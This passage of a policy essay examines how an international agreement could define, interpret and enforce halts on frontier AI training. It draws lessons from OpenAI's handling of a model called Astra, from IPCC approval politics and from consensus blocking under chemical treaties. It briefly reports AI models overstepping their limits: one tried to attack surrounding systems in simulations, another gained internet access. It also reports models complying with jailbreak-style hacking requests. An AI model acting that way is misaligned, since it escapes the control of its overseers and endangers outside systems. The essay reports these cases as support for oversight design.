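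Whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised depends, again, on how one reads the wording. If the duty to halt begins when the company designates a model as Critical, it began on September 1, by which time OpenAI had already judged its safeguards sufficient, so there was nothing left to halt. If it begins when the company cannot rule out the Critical level, it began on August 7, and OpenAI complied only in part.

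The duty also ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could mean writing them down rather than putting them in place. On that reading, an adequate list of new controls could end a halt on the day it began. Elsewhere the framework is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but it gives no figure for how much reduction is sufficient.

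Critics can dispute the conditions for lifting a halt as easily as those for starting one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modeled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Despite these large improvements, Astra still complied with about one in twelve of those hacking requests, and the framework doesn't establish whether that is good enough once the company adds its other layers of protection.

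Someone suspicious of OpenAI could point to a pattern. The company resolved the February ambiguity in its own favor in the same document that introduced the model. It left the July question unanswered. It restarted its largest run four days before declaring that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it announced a rewrite of the rule eleven days after finding that the rule might apply. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains.

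The same events also support a more favorable view of OpenAI. The company disclosed a finding about an unreleased model that outsiders could not have made themselves, and did so within a day. It acted before it had proof. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitored. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic said its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, and noted that neither company was stopping.

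The rewrite is also less suspicious than its timing suggests. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It then judged Astra by the old definition, word for word, although it could have changed the definition first.

The kinder account explains the August 7 announcement better, because a company that only wanted to escape its rule would have kept quiet. But the public record cannot establish anyone's motives, and an agreement should not depend on them. OpenAI announced its finding voluntarily. Under the same arrangement, a less careful developer could have kept testing for months, built its safeguards in the meantime, and designated the model on the day it was ready for release.

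OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By then it had again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

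On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training now takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A rule triggered by an event, such as a model reaching the internet, leaves less to argue about than a rule triggered by a capability. But an event-based rule takes effect only after some barrier has failed. An agreement meant to stop development before then would still need to set and define capability thresholds.

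### Changing the measure

A numerical threshold seems to avoid arguments over adjectives like "dangerous". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), when Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI capability on November 30, they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

To calculate perplexity, testers give a model a text it has not seen. The model reads the text in short pieces called tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the model gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its perplexity is

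(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity has advantages for a halt agreement because measuring it takes little compute and does not involve testing anything dangerous. It also changes smoothly as models improve, so a developer can tell when it is approaching a limit.

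Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make it good at tasks such as programming. The later stage can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions, so a developer near a perplexity limit could put its computing power into that stage and keep improving the model without crossing the limit.

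A model's perplexity also depends on seemingly minor technical choices, such as how the developer's software splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a whole passage a probability of 2<sup>−600</sup>. If the software splits the passage into 200 tokens, the perplexity is 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8. If it splits the passage into 150 longer tokens, the perplexity is 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, even though the model has predicted the passage equally well. Testers can correct for this by calculating the score per character, but they would still have to agree on which texts to use, how to keep them out of the training data and which version of the model to measure.

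Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, so he does not seem to have been stalling. Still, two developers that say they want to pace AI development disagreed about the measure within four days. Because every measure has defects, a party that wanted no limit could make honest-sounding objections to each one in turn.

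Using several measures in an agreement can reduce the incentive to game any one of them, but the agreement must then specify how to combine the results. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High only if it passed the mark on all three of its hacking tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model in the series, had stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. Suppose that each of three tests catches a dangerous system 90% of the time, wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others. If all three must flag a system, they will catch a dangerous one about 73% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 0.1% of the time. If one flag is enough, those rates rise to 99.9% and about 27%.

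| Marks a system must pass to count as dangerous | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 27% |

Someone who wants to change how often the agreement halts development can do so by changing the word "all" to "any", or the reverse, without altering the tests or their passing marks. The effect would be smaller in practice because real tests tend to share blind spots.

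### Rules for interpreting and changing a threshold

The parties to an agreement can attach worked examples to each threshold before anyone knows whose system will reach it. One example might describe a system that breaks into a single well-defended company through a previously unknown flaw, without being instructed to attack it, and state whether that counts as Critical. Another might describe a system with High hacking ability and uncertain autonomy. If there had been examples on both sides of the threshold, people would have argued after July about which one the facts resembled, which is a narrower question than what "all severity levels" means. A developer could aim to stay just outside the examples, so the agreement should state that they illustrate the definition but don't cover every case, which leaves some of the vagueness in place.

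Someone other than the developer must also have the final say on what the threshold means. In the leaded gasoline case, judges decided what "will endanger" meant, and both Ethyl and the government had to accept their reading. An AI agreement could give this job to a small body of lawyers and engineers, separate from the assessment panel. The panel would report what a system did, and the interpreters would rule on whether that met the definition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports public institutions that evaluate models before release. But if evaluators only report results, interpretation would be left to whoever wrote the threshold.

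Developers should be able to ask for a ruling in advance, as taxpayers can in many countries. The Midas Project argued in February that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before releasing the model. An advance ruling would have done that. The interpreters would publish their rulings, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and follow them in later cases. They would know less about each system than its developer and would sometimes be wrong.

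When a developer has written its own threshold, the interpreters could borrow the contract-law rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the February argument, because it described its own wording as ambiguous. The rule encourages clear drafting, but it also gives developers a reason to set thresholds so high that no system will reach them. It does not help interpret a text that member states wrote together.

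The leaded gasoline case took more than two years to go from regulation to final ruling, which would be far too long for AI. An agreement could require the interpreters to issue a written ruling within 14 days of a serious incident, a listed test result, or a member state's request supported by evidence. They would rule that the system had crossed the threshold, that it had not, or that the evidence was inconclusive. If it was inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof would lose. The interpreters would explain their findings on each part of the definition.

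The developer would have to state its position on every part in the first few days, and it could not raise a new objection after losing on the others. Fourteen days may be too short to understand an incident as complicated as the one in July, so the interpreters could revise a determination when new evidence arrived, but it would stand until they did.

The determination should also be separate from any judgment about safeguards. OpenAI announced its determination about Astra and its judgment about the safeguards on the same day. A developer that is allowed to announce the two together has a reason to delay declaring a system dangerous until it can also declare it safe.

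Nobody should be able to change a threshold for a system while a case about that system is open. The rule has to cover clarifications too, because one issued after testing can have the same effect on the case as an amendment.

The freeze should apply to each case, not to the whole text. Developers produce new systems so often that some case would nearly always be open, and a party could block every improvement to the agreement by starting another. Member states could revise the text at any time, but the revision would apply only to cases opened afterward.

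Testers should be free to add a new test during a case, as long as nobody can discard the results of the old one, because tests become less reliable as they age. Astra scored 100% on an established test of hacking ability, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that one. A ban on new tests would have prevented this check.

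A freeze would also rule out an exception in OpenAI's framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. A single company facing reckless competitors can defend such a clause, but in an agreement among governments it would let one member's violation weaken the threshold for all the others, possibly in the middle of a case. Without the clause, however, a developer under a halt would have to remain halted while a rival that had broken the rules continued, unless the other members could make the rival stop too.

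## Governments contesting the findings of a scientific panel

Member states with a stake in a developer also have reason to dispute what an assessment panel reports. Governments have argued for more than thirty years over the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988 to assess climate research. Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports without pay, while its 195 member governments fund the panel, set its schedule and approve the most widely read pages of the reports.

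### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedures for preparing reports. Governments agree on an outline, a schedule and a budget, and nominate experts. A bureau elected by the governments then chooses the authors from these nominees and others. The authors assess the published research and write a draft. Other experts review it, and then experts and governments review a second draft. The authors revise after each round and draft a short summary for policymakers.

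Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room. Because the IPCC works by consensus, one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Delegates accept the full chapters without debating their wording, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content.

The summary must agree with the chapters, and under the rules the senior authors "should be consulted" to ensure this. Formally, this gives them much less than a veto, but a delegate who wants a sentence that contradicts the chapters has to argue with the people who wrote them. After delegates approve a summary, the authors may also have to adjust the chapters to match it.

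| Step | What a state can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, schedule and budget | Withhold agreement | Nothing in the rules |
| Choice of authors | Nominate experts who share its views | The bureau chooses, and can look beyond the nominations |
| Reviews | Send many objections, or ask for more time | Authors must consider comments but need not accept them |
| Approval of the summary | Object to a sentence until others soften or drop it | The summary must agree with the chapters |
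| Acceptance of the chapters | Refuse to accept them | Delegates do not go through the text line by line |
| Use in negotiations | Refuse to endorse the report | The report is already public |

*The Politics of Approval* describes the session in which governments approve a summary line by line as their last chance to shape the text. Delegates met in Switzerland in March 2023 to approve the final summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment. According to Quartz, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway watered down language on cutting emissions. China tried to delete the finding on how fast emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, but accepted the same figures in a chart. The meeting ended two days late. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* adds the United States to the countries that weakened the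 summary. A government could use China's approach to play down a finding about AI, making it harder to notice without disputing it.

### Madrid, 1995

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second assessment of climate science. They argued most about chapter 8, on whether people had already changed the climate, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, wanted a weaker conclusion with more qualifications. Delegates tried more than two dozen words to describe the human influence before Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, proposed "discernible". The sentence they approved gave the objectors a cautious adjective but kept the finding: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

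After the meeting, Santer revised chapter 8 to answer comments from governments and other reviewers. He also cut a closing summary because the other chapters did not have one. When the report came out in 1996, the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied for fossil fuel companies and other industries, accused him of "scientific cleansing". Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had led the US National Academy of Sciences and later advised the tobacco company RJ Reynolds on research grants, repeated the accusation in *The Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that he had never seen a "more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He claimed that someone had removed cautious sentences after the scientists and governments had accepted the text, including the statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

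Seitz was right that the sentences had been removed, but he drew the wrong conclusion. The IPCC's rules required authors to revise after review, governments had asked for changes, and the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Santer and about forty colleagues said so in a letter to the same newspaper. Later IPCC assessments, drawing on much more evidence, made stronger statements about human influence on the climate.

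Still, the IPCC had made the attack easier, because readers could not easily see who had changed what, or why. Under procedures adopted in 1999 and since amended, review editors oversee how authors handle comments, and authors must list any change they make to a chapter to match the summary. An AI panel should keep such a list from the start, because a government or developer that has lost the argument over a finding can still, without any scientific evidence, attack how the final text was written.

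### The refusal to "welcome" a report, 2018

At the Paris climate summit in 2015, governments invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Their delegates approved the report's summary line by line in October 2018. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The talks work by consensus, so their scientific advisory body ended its session without an agreed text on the report.

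American officials said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. The United States had already said in South Korea that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. The summit's closing decision instead welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

The four states had agreed to every line of the summary, which made it awkward to dispute the findings, so they refused to "welcome" the report. Their refusal left the report unchanged and did little harm, because nothing depended on whether states welcomed it. If an AI agreement required member states to welcome or adopt the panel's report before a halt could begin, the same refusal could keep a system in training for months. The duty to act should therefore begin when the panel delivers its report.

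### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments now disagree about when the seventh assessment should appear. It has three main parts, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. In January 2024 governments agreed to complete a synthesis of all three by late 2029, but they did not agree on dates for the parts themselves. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second one ends in November 2028. One group of governments wants all three parts finished in time for the stocktake, while the other wants the parts on impacts and on emissions to follow in 2029.

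In *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, Basu (2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya as the countries resisting the faster schedule. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that wants the reports in time for the stocktake, also lists South Africa among the objectors at the October 2025 session.

These governments say that the faster schedule would shut out developing countries. Kenya's IPCC representative argued that it gives researchers in those countries too little time to do and publish studies. Review periods for different parts would overlap, which is hard on ministries with few climate specialists. Saudi Arabia added that the IPCC serves a broader purpose than the stocktake and that it would be "improper" to compress its work to meet an outside date.

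According to Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the standoff, the scientists who lead the three parts replied that they had made the reviews overlap on purpose, so that experts could read two drafts together. Luxembourg pointed out that the pandemic had delayed the sixth assessment, so the fifth was the fairer comparison, and that the schedule was not rushed compared with the fifth. The lead scientists then offered longer reviews and later approval dates, but there was still no agreement.

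*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes four options that governments had by October 2026. Under the lead scientists' compromise, the last part of the IPCC's assessment would appear in September 2028. Under the schedule that Saudi Arabia and India prefer, it would appear in July 2029. The global stocktake would end during the ten months between those dates, and the next one is not due until 2033. A short delay to the evidence can therefore be enough for a party that wants to weaken a decision with a fixed date.

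Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also that there were legitimate comments about inclusion. Small and poor countries do have trouble taking part. An IPCC session in Hangzhou in early 2025 ran more than 30 hours over schedule, and many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. When governments met online in December 2026, fewer than ten African countries managed to participate, a negotiator from Chad said.

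But the Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries group, which have some of the smallest delegations, have pushed for the faster schedule. This is some evidence that inclusion isn't the objectors' main concern, but a large developing country may have its own reasons to want more of its research in the report.

The record of the March 2026 session in Bangkok is also mixed. Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, report that the timetable was missing from the draft agenda because Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, saw no sign of flexibility. Most of the countries that insisted on discussing it want the slower schedule, among them Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia. A government that only wanted to stall could have accepted the omission. But Saudi Arabia also proposed requiring consensus for every IPCC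 decision, even on procedure, and joined India in opposing any time limit on a review of the IPCC's rules. Both positions would give each member more power to delay, whatever its motives.

Skea had warned that governments had to choose a schedule by the end of 2026 if the reports were to be ready for the stocktake. He suspended the October session in Addis Ababa, the sixth in a row to end without a choice. By then some governments were also objecting to budgets that they thought presupposed one of the schedules. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's staff could not have spent even the money they had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting reports that governments agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and again put off choosing a schedule.

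The authors are still drafting the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7), and governments will return to its timeline in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, one of its lead scientists, called the announcement "misleading" because of the conditions attached, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

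Governments took between 7 and 23 months to agree on a timetable for each of the first six assessments, but they have now spent 41 months on the seventh. If Skea's deadline was right, the countries that wanted later reports have already got much of what they wanted without persuading the others or holding a vote.

### The case for government approval

Despite these episodes, there is a good reason to have governments approve the text line by line. A government that has accepted each sentence finds it hard to dismiss the report as the work of activists or foreign rivals, and ministers can quote the summary to one another as common ground. Approval also makes the text cautious, so its findings are difficult to call alarmist, especially when Saudi Arabia has accepted them.

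Governments have also been right to contest a panel's findings. In 1995 an IPCC chapter on the economics of climate change put a much lower money value on a death in a poor country than on one in a rich country, in some calculations about a fifteenth as much. India and other developing countries objected. The economists would not change the chapter, but the approved summary said that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries. The summary described the debate fairly, and the chapter's estimates had relied on a moral judgment without making it clear.

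Another chapter, published in 2007, stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. This was badly wrong, and the IPCC admitted the error in 2010. The Japanese government had asked during the review how certain the claim was, but the claim stayed in. It did not appear in the summary that delegates approve line by line.

Neither case shows that governments need a veto. Japan's question would have been enough if someone had made the authors answer it properly. Approval also does not bind a government for long. In 2018 the United States said it did not endorse a report whose summary it had just helped to approve, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC.

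Letting governments approve a report sentence by sentence also has less advantage for AI than for climate. An IPCC report triggers no automatic action, so the scientists can influence policy only by persuading governments, which is easier if governments feel that the report is partly theirs. Under a halt agreement, member states would have accepted in advance the consequences of a finding that a system had crossed a capability threshold. Their agreement with each sentence would therefore matter less, and a government that wanted its developer to continue would gain far more from the power to edit one.

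### Two scientific panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About thirty governments and several international organizations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what the report says. The second full edition came out in February 2026 without the endorsement of the United States, as Bengio confirmed. The United States had backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second.

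The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel is to produce one summary report a year, the first for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

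| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | A bureau elected by governments | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Can governments change the text? | Yes, in the summary | They can comment through advisers | The founding resolution gives them no such power |
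| How dissent appears | In the report, or in the record of the session | In the text, where experts disagree | The founding resolution leaves this to the panel |
| Governments that stood apart | Several, depending on the issue | The United States, in 2026 | The United States and Paraguay |

The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report also included an objection from one adviser, who was satisfied with the findings but thought the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what anyone did. The objection did not delay publication.

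Both AI panels are freer from governments than the IPCC is, but neither has been tested as the IPCC has. Governments can safely leave them alone because the panels' findings impose no duties. The panels mostly assess published research, so they can say little about a system that a developer has not released. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI. A government resisting a halt could exploit this exclusion by claiming that the system was for defense.

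### Rules for an assessment panel

A panel's authors should have the last word on its findings. The IPCC record partly supports this. Its chapters, which scientists control, have been more detailed and less diluted than the summaries, but the glacier mistake appeared in a chapter, so control by scientists does not prevent error. An AI panel could let every member state comment in writing on a draft and require the authors to publish a reply to each comment. If the authors had ignored a serious question, a review editor who had not worked on the draft could send it back once, without extending the deadline.

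States and scientists who disagree should be able to record their dissent without blocking the report. The IPCC has a model for this in its technical papers, which are short reports based on earlier assessments. Governments review these papers but do not approve them. If the text does not adequately reflect a view that a government raised in the final review, the authors can put that view in a footnote. For its main reports, the IPCC (2024) asks review editors to make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains.

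A dissenting footnote gives a developer something official to quote, and it may attach a weak objection to a strong finding. The panel could reduce this problem by requiring the objector to sign the dissent and identify the evidence behind it, but governments do not always want that. In Bangkok, Germany and France asked for session records that showed which country had said what, while Saudi Arabia opposed counting the speakers on each side and India said the numbers did not matter in a body that works by consensus. The IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) recounts the dispute since 2024 without naming any country that objected. Outsiders know which countries objected mainly because reporters were allowed in.

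The case for a fixed publication date is the strongest, since the dispute over the IPCC's seventh assessment could hardly have arisen if governments had not had the power to set the date. An AI agreement could require the panel to report a set number of days after it receives the test results, perhaps three weeks, with whatever evidence it has. The IPCC's pace would be too slow, because its rules normally require at least fourteen weeks of review in total.

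The panel's budget needs the same protection as its fixed date. If member states fail to agree on a budget, the previous year's should continue automatically. Otherwise, a state that cannot move the date will try to block the funding. A fixed date puts poorer members at a disadvantage, as Kenya says about the climate reports. The agreement could include money to pay for their experts and provide drafts in several languages, which would address this complaint without moving the date.

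Panel members should disclose their conflicts of interest, as the UN panel's members must, but the three IPCC episodes offer little support for this rule. None of them was about a scientist's hidden interests, and Saudi Arabia's interest in selling oil was already well known in Madrid. Reviews of passive smoking provide better evidence, because their authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted their conclusions. Disclosure would matter more in AI than it has at the IPCC, because many of the leading AI experts have worked for a developer or hold shares in one. Governments that comment on a draft should also have to disclose any stake they hold in the developer.

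The people who establish the facts should not also decide what to do about them. The IPCC only partly follows this rule. It is not allowed to recommend policies, but the governments that will negotiate over its findings also approve the summary of them. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, told Carbon Brief that the result is "a series of negotiations" that begins with the summary and continues through the stocktake. In 2018, by contrast, the report was already finished when the four states refused to welcome it, so their refusal could not change the findings.

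If states cannot edit the panel's report and a halt follows from it, they will try to influence who sits on the panel. Russia has already complained that the selection of authors for the seventh assessment was unfair to it. Member states should therefore appoint the panel before any case arises, for staggered terms, with a limit on members from any one country. They should not be able to remove a member while a case is open. Members from a developer's home country could give evidence on its system but should not vote on it.

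## Blocking the decision after the experts have reported

Even if governments cannot edit or delay a panel's report, a halt may still need the decision body's approval. Many treaty bodies decide by consensus, so a measure passes only if no member formally objects. Under this rule, a single government can block a halt by objecting, without having to refute the panel or find allies, and the activity continues as before.

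Consensus becomes much harder to reach as membership grows. Suppose an AI agreement has 20 member states, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a halt, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If the halt needed support from only three quarters of the members, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time. In practice the chance of consensus would be below 36%, because a government whose developer faces the halt is very likely to object.

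### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has 167 parties. If a chemical is on its main list, Annex III, exporters need the importing country's permission before they ship it. The convention does not ban anything (Rotterdam Convention, 2023). Listing usually starts when countries in at least two regions report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. An expert committee checks these reports against the treaty's criteria. If the reports meet the criteria, the committee recommends listing the chemical and drafts a guide to its hazards. The parties then decide by consensus whether to list it.

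Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is used mostly in cement roofing and pipes. The committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met all the criteria for listing. But Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru opposed the listing, so it failed. The parties have now discussed chrysotile at ten conferences without listing it.

The objectors have changed. In 2011 they were Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to a UN spokesman quoted by Insurance Journal (2011). India had dropped its objection by then but objected again in 2025. Canada, once a large exporter, dropped its opposition in 2012 and later banned asbestos. In 2025 Iran spoke in favor of listing, while Belarus, which had only just joined the treaty, spoke against it. Of these countries, only Kyrgyzstan objected in all three years. Under a consensus rule, a block can continue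 after most of the original objectors have withdrawn, as long as at least one country objects at each meeting.

Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, recorded the arguments at the latest conference, in Geneva in May 2025. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Thirty-three countries and the European Union spoke in favor of listing it.

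The claim that there is no evidence is wrong. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes chrysotile, like every other form of asbestos, as a cause of cancer in humans. But in 2006 the parties found only that chrysotile met the treaty's criteria. According to a draft report from the Rotterdam Convention (2025), one delegate pointed out that the treaty calls for a review of national bans and restrictions, not a full scientific assessment of each chemical. A government can therefore accept that finding and still dispute how dangerous chrysotile is. An AI agreement could avoid this gap by having its panel answer the exact question a halt depends on.

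The objectors are more candid when they make the economic argument. Listed chemicals remain legal to trade, so the objectors presumably fear that buyers would treat a listing as a warning. For pesticides this fear has some basis, because the UN's food agency treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous and some private certification schemes refer to the list. But chrysotile is not a pesticide, and a study cited by the European Union found little or no effect on the price or availability of four listed pesticides. If buyers did turn away from chrysotile after reading about its hazards, the treaty would be working as intended.

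Some unions and the Swiss labor charity Solidar Suisse told the conference that the chrysotile industry cites the failure to list the material as evidence that it is safe. People who don't know about the consensus rule could easily mistake chrysotile's absence from the list for a scientific judgment. An AI developer whose home government had blocked a halt could likewise claim that an international body had examined its system and found no reason to stop it.

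### Attempts to allow a vote

The treaty requires consensus to add a chemical to Annex III, but the parties can amend the treaty itself by a three-quarters vote as a last resort, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments* page. In 2023 Switzerland, speaking for 14 sponsors, tried to use that power to create a second list for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the parties had failed to add to Annex III. Under the proposal, three quarters of the participating states could add a chemical to the new list, and exporters would need the importing country's permission, as with Annex III.

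Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, reports that the parties then argued for two days about who should chair the working group. Russia and Saudi Arabia said that the revised text was in effect a new proposal and needed six months' notice. China said that the proposal really amended Annex III and so needed consensus. When Nigeria called for a vote on the last day, Russia appealed against the president's decision to allow one and lost by secret ballot. Russia then objected that the text was not available in all UN languages, and lost a second secret ballot. The voting took six hours in all.

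The amendment won 92 of the 132 votes cast (70%), according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023). It needed three quarters and fell seven votes short, so 40 states preserved a rule that lets a single state block a listing.

Some of the opponents' objections were reasonable. The treaty allows a vote only after every effort at consensus has failed, and the parties were seeing this proposal for the first time. Adopting it would also have changed less than its sponsors hoped. It could not take effect until three quarters of the parties had ratified it, and it would have bound only those that did, so Russia or Kazakhstan could have kept exporting chrysotile under the old rules.

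In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item from the agenda if the parties had not settled it after three regular meetings. HEJSupport's *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions* gives chrysotile as an example of an item the rule would have affected. Under consensus, the rule would have let one country block an item permanently by refusing it at three meetings, though there is a case for not repeating the same debate for twenty years. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

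The 2025 conference ended with chrysotile and seven other recommended chemicals still unlisted, and it again postponed a decision on the general voting rules. The parties did list two pesticides after about ten years of delay. Countries that used those pesticides had been blocking them, whereas producers account for nearly all the remaining blocks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). Finding a substitute may lead a user to drop its objection, but it doesn't remove a producer's interest in selling the chemical. The parties will return to chrysotile in Panama City, tentatively in April 2027.

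### Endosulfan and the power to vote

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Its measures are much stricter than Rotterdam's but easier to adopt, because three quarters of the parties voting can list a chemical if consensus fails. Its expert committee can also decide by vote.

The committee examined endosulfan, a pesticide that India produced and used more than any other country, in three stages. It first asked whether the chemical was toxic, persistent and able to travel long distances, then whether it was likely to do serious harm far from where farmers used it, and finally what controls would achieve and cost. The committee voted to advance endosulfan in 2008, 2009 and 2010, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010). The 2009 vote was 22 to 1, with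 three abstentions. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Endosulfan In Stockholm Convention* reports that the Indian member asked for the record to show that he opposed voting at all. In 2010, 24 members voted to recommend a ban and none voted against, according to Tupper's report from the meeting, *Dispatch from Geneva 4*.

When the recommendation reached the parties in April 2011, India began to call for consensus because it feared being isolated in a vote, according to Down To Earth's *Endosulfan banned, conditionally*. The parties then agreed to list endosulfan for elimination, with exemptions for certain uses. The possibility of a vote gave India a reason to negotiate, because if it held out, it would probably lose and have less influence over the exemptions.

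By contrast, under the Rotterdam rule in 2008, India was the only country blocking a requirement to obtain consent for endosulfan shipments, according to *India isolated in Rome for playing into industry hands*. The Centre for Science and Environment's *India's Consent takes Endosulfan on the PIC List* reports that India dropped its objection in June 2011, two months after the Stockholm decision. The Stockholm decision may not have been the only cause, since India's Supreme Court had suspended the pesticide's production and sale in May.

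On May 4, 2025, the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate another pesticide, chlorpyrifos. Four days later, at the same joint conference in Geneva, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention could not reach the consensus needed to require consent for shipments of it. Most of the governments belong to both treaties, and the evidence had not changed. Some objectors thought a second set of controls unnecessary, but under a voting rule they would have had to persuade other governments of that.

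Majority voting can prevent one country from stopping the others, but it has its own drawbacks. The chlorpyrifos listing came with many exemptions, some of which the experts had not reviewed. A listing also may not bind a country that was outvoted, because parties can opt out within a year, and some, including India, have declared that no new listing binds them until they ratify it.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

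A majority rule still requires the supporters of a measure to assemble enough votes. A reversed vote puts that work on its opponents.

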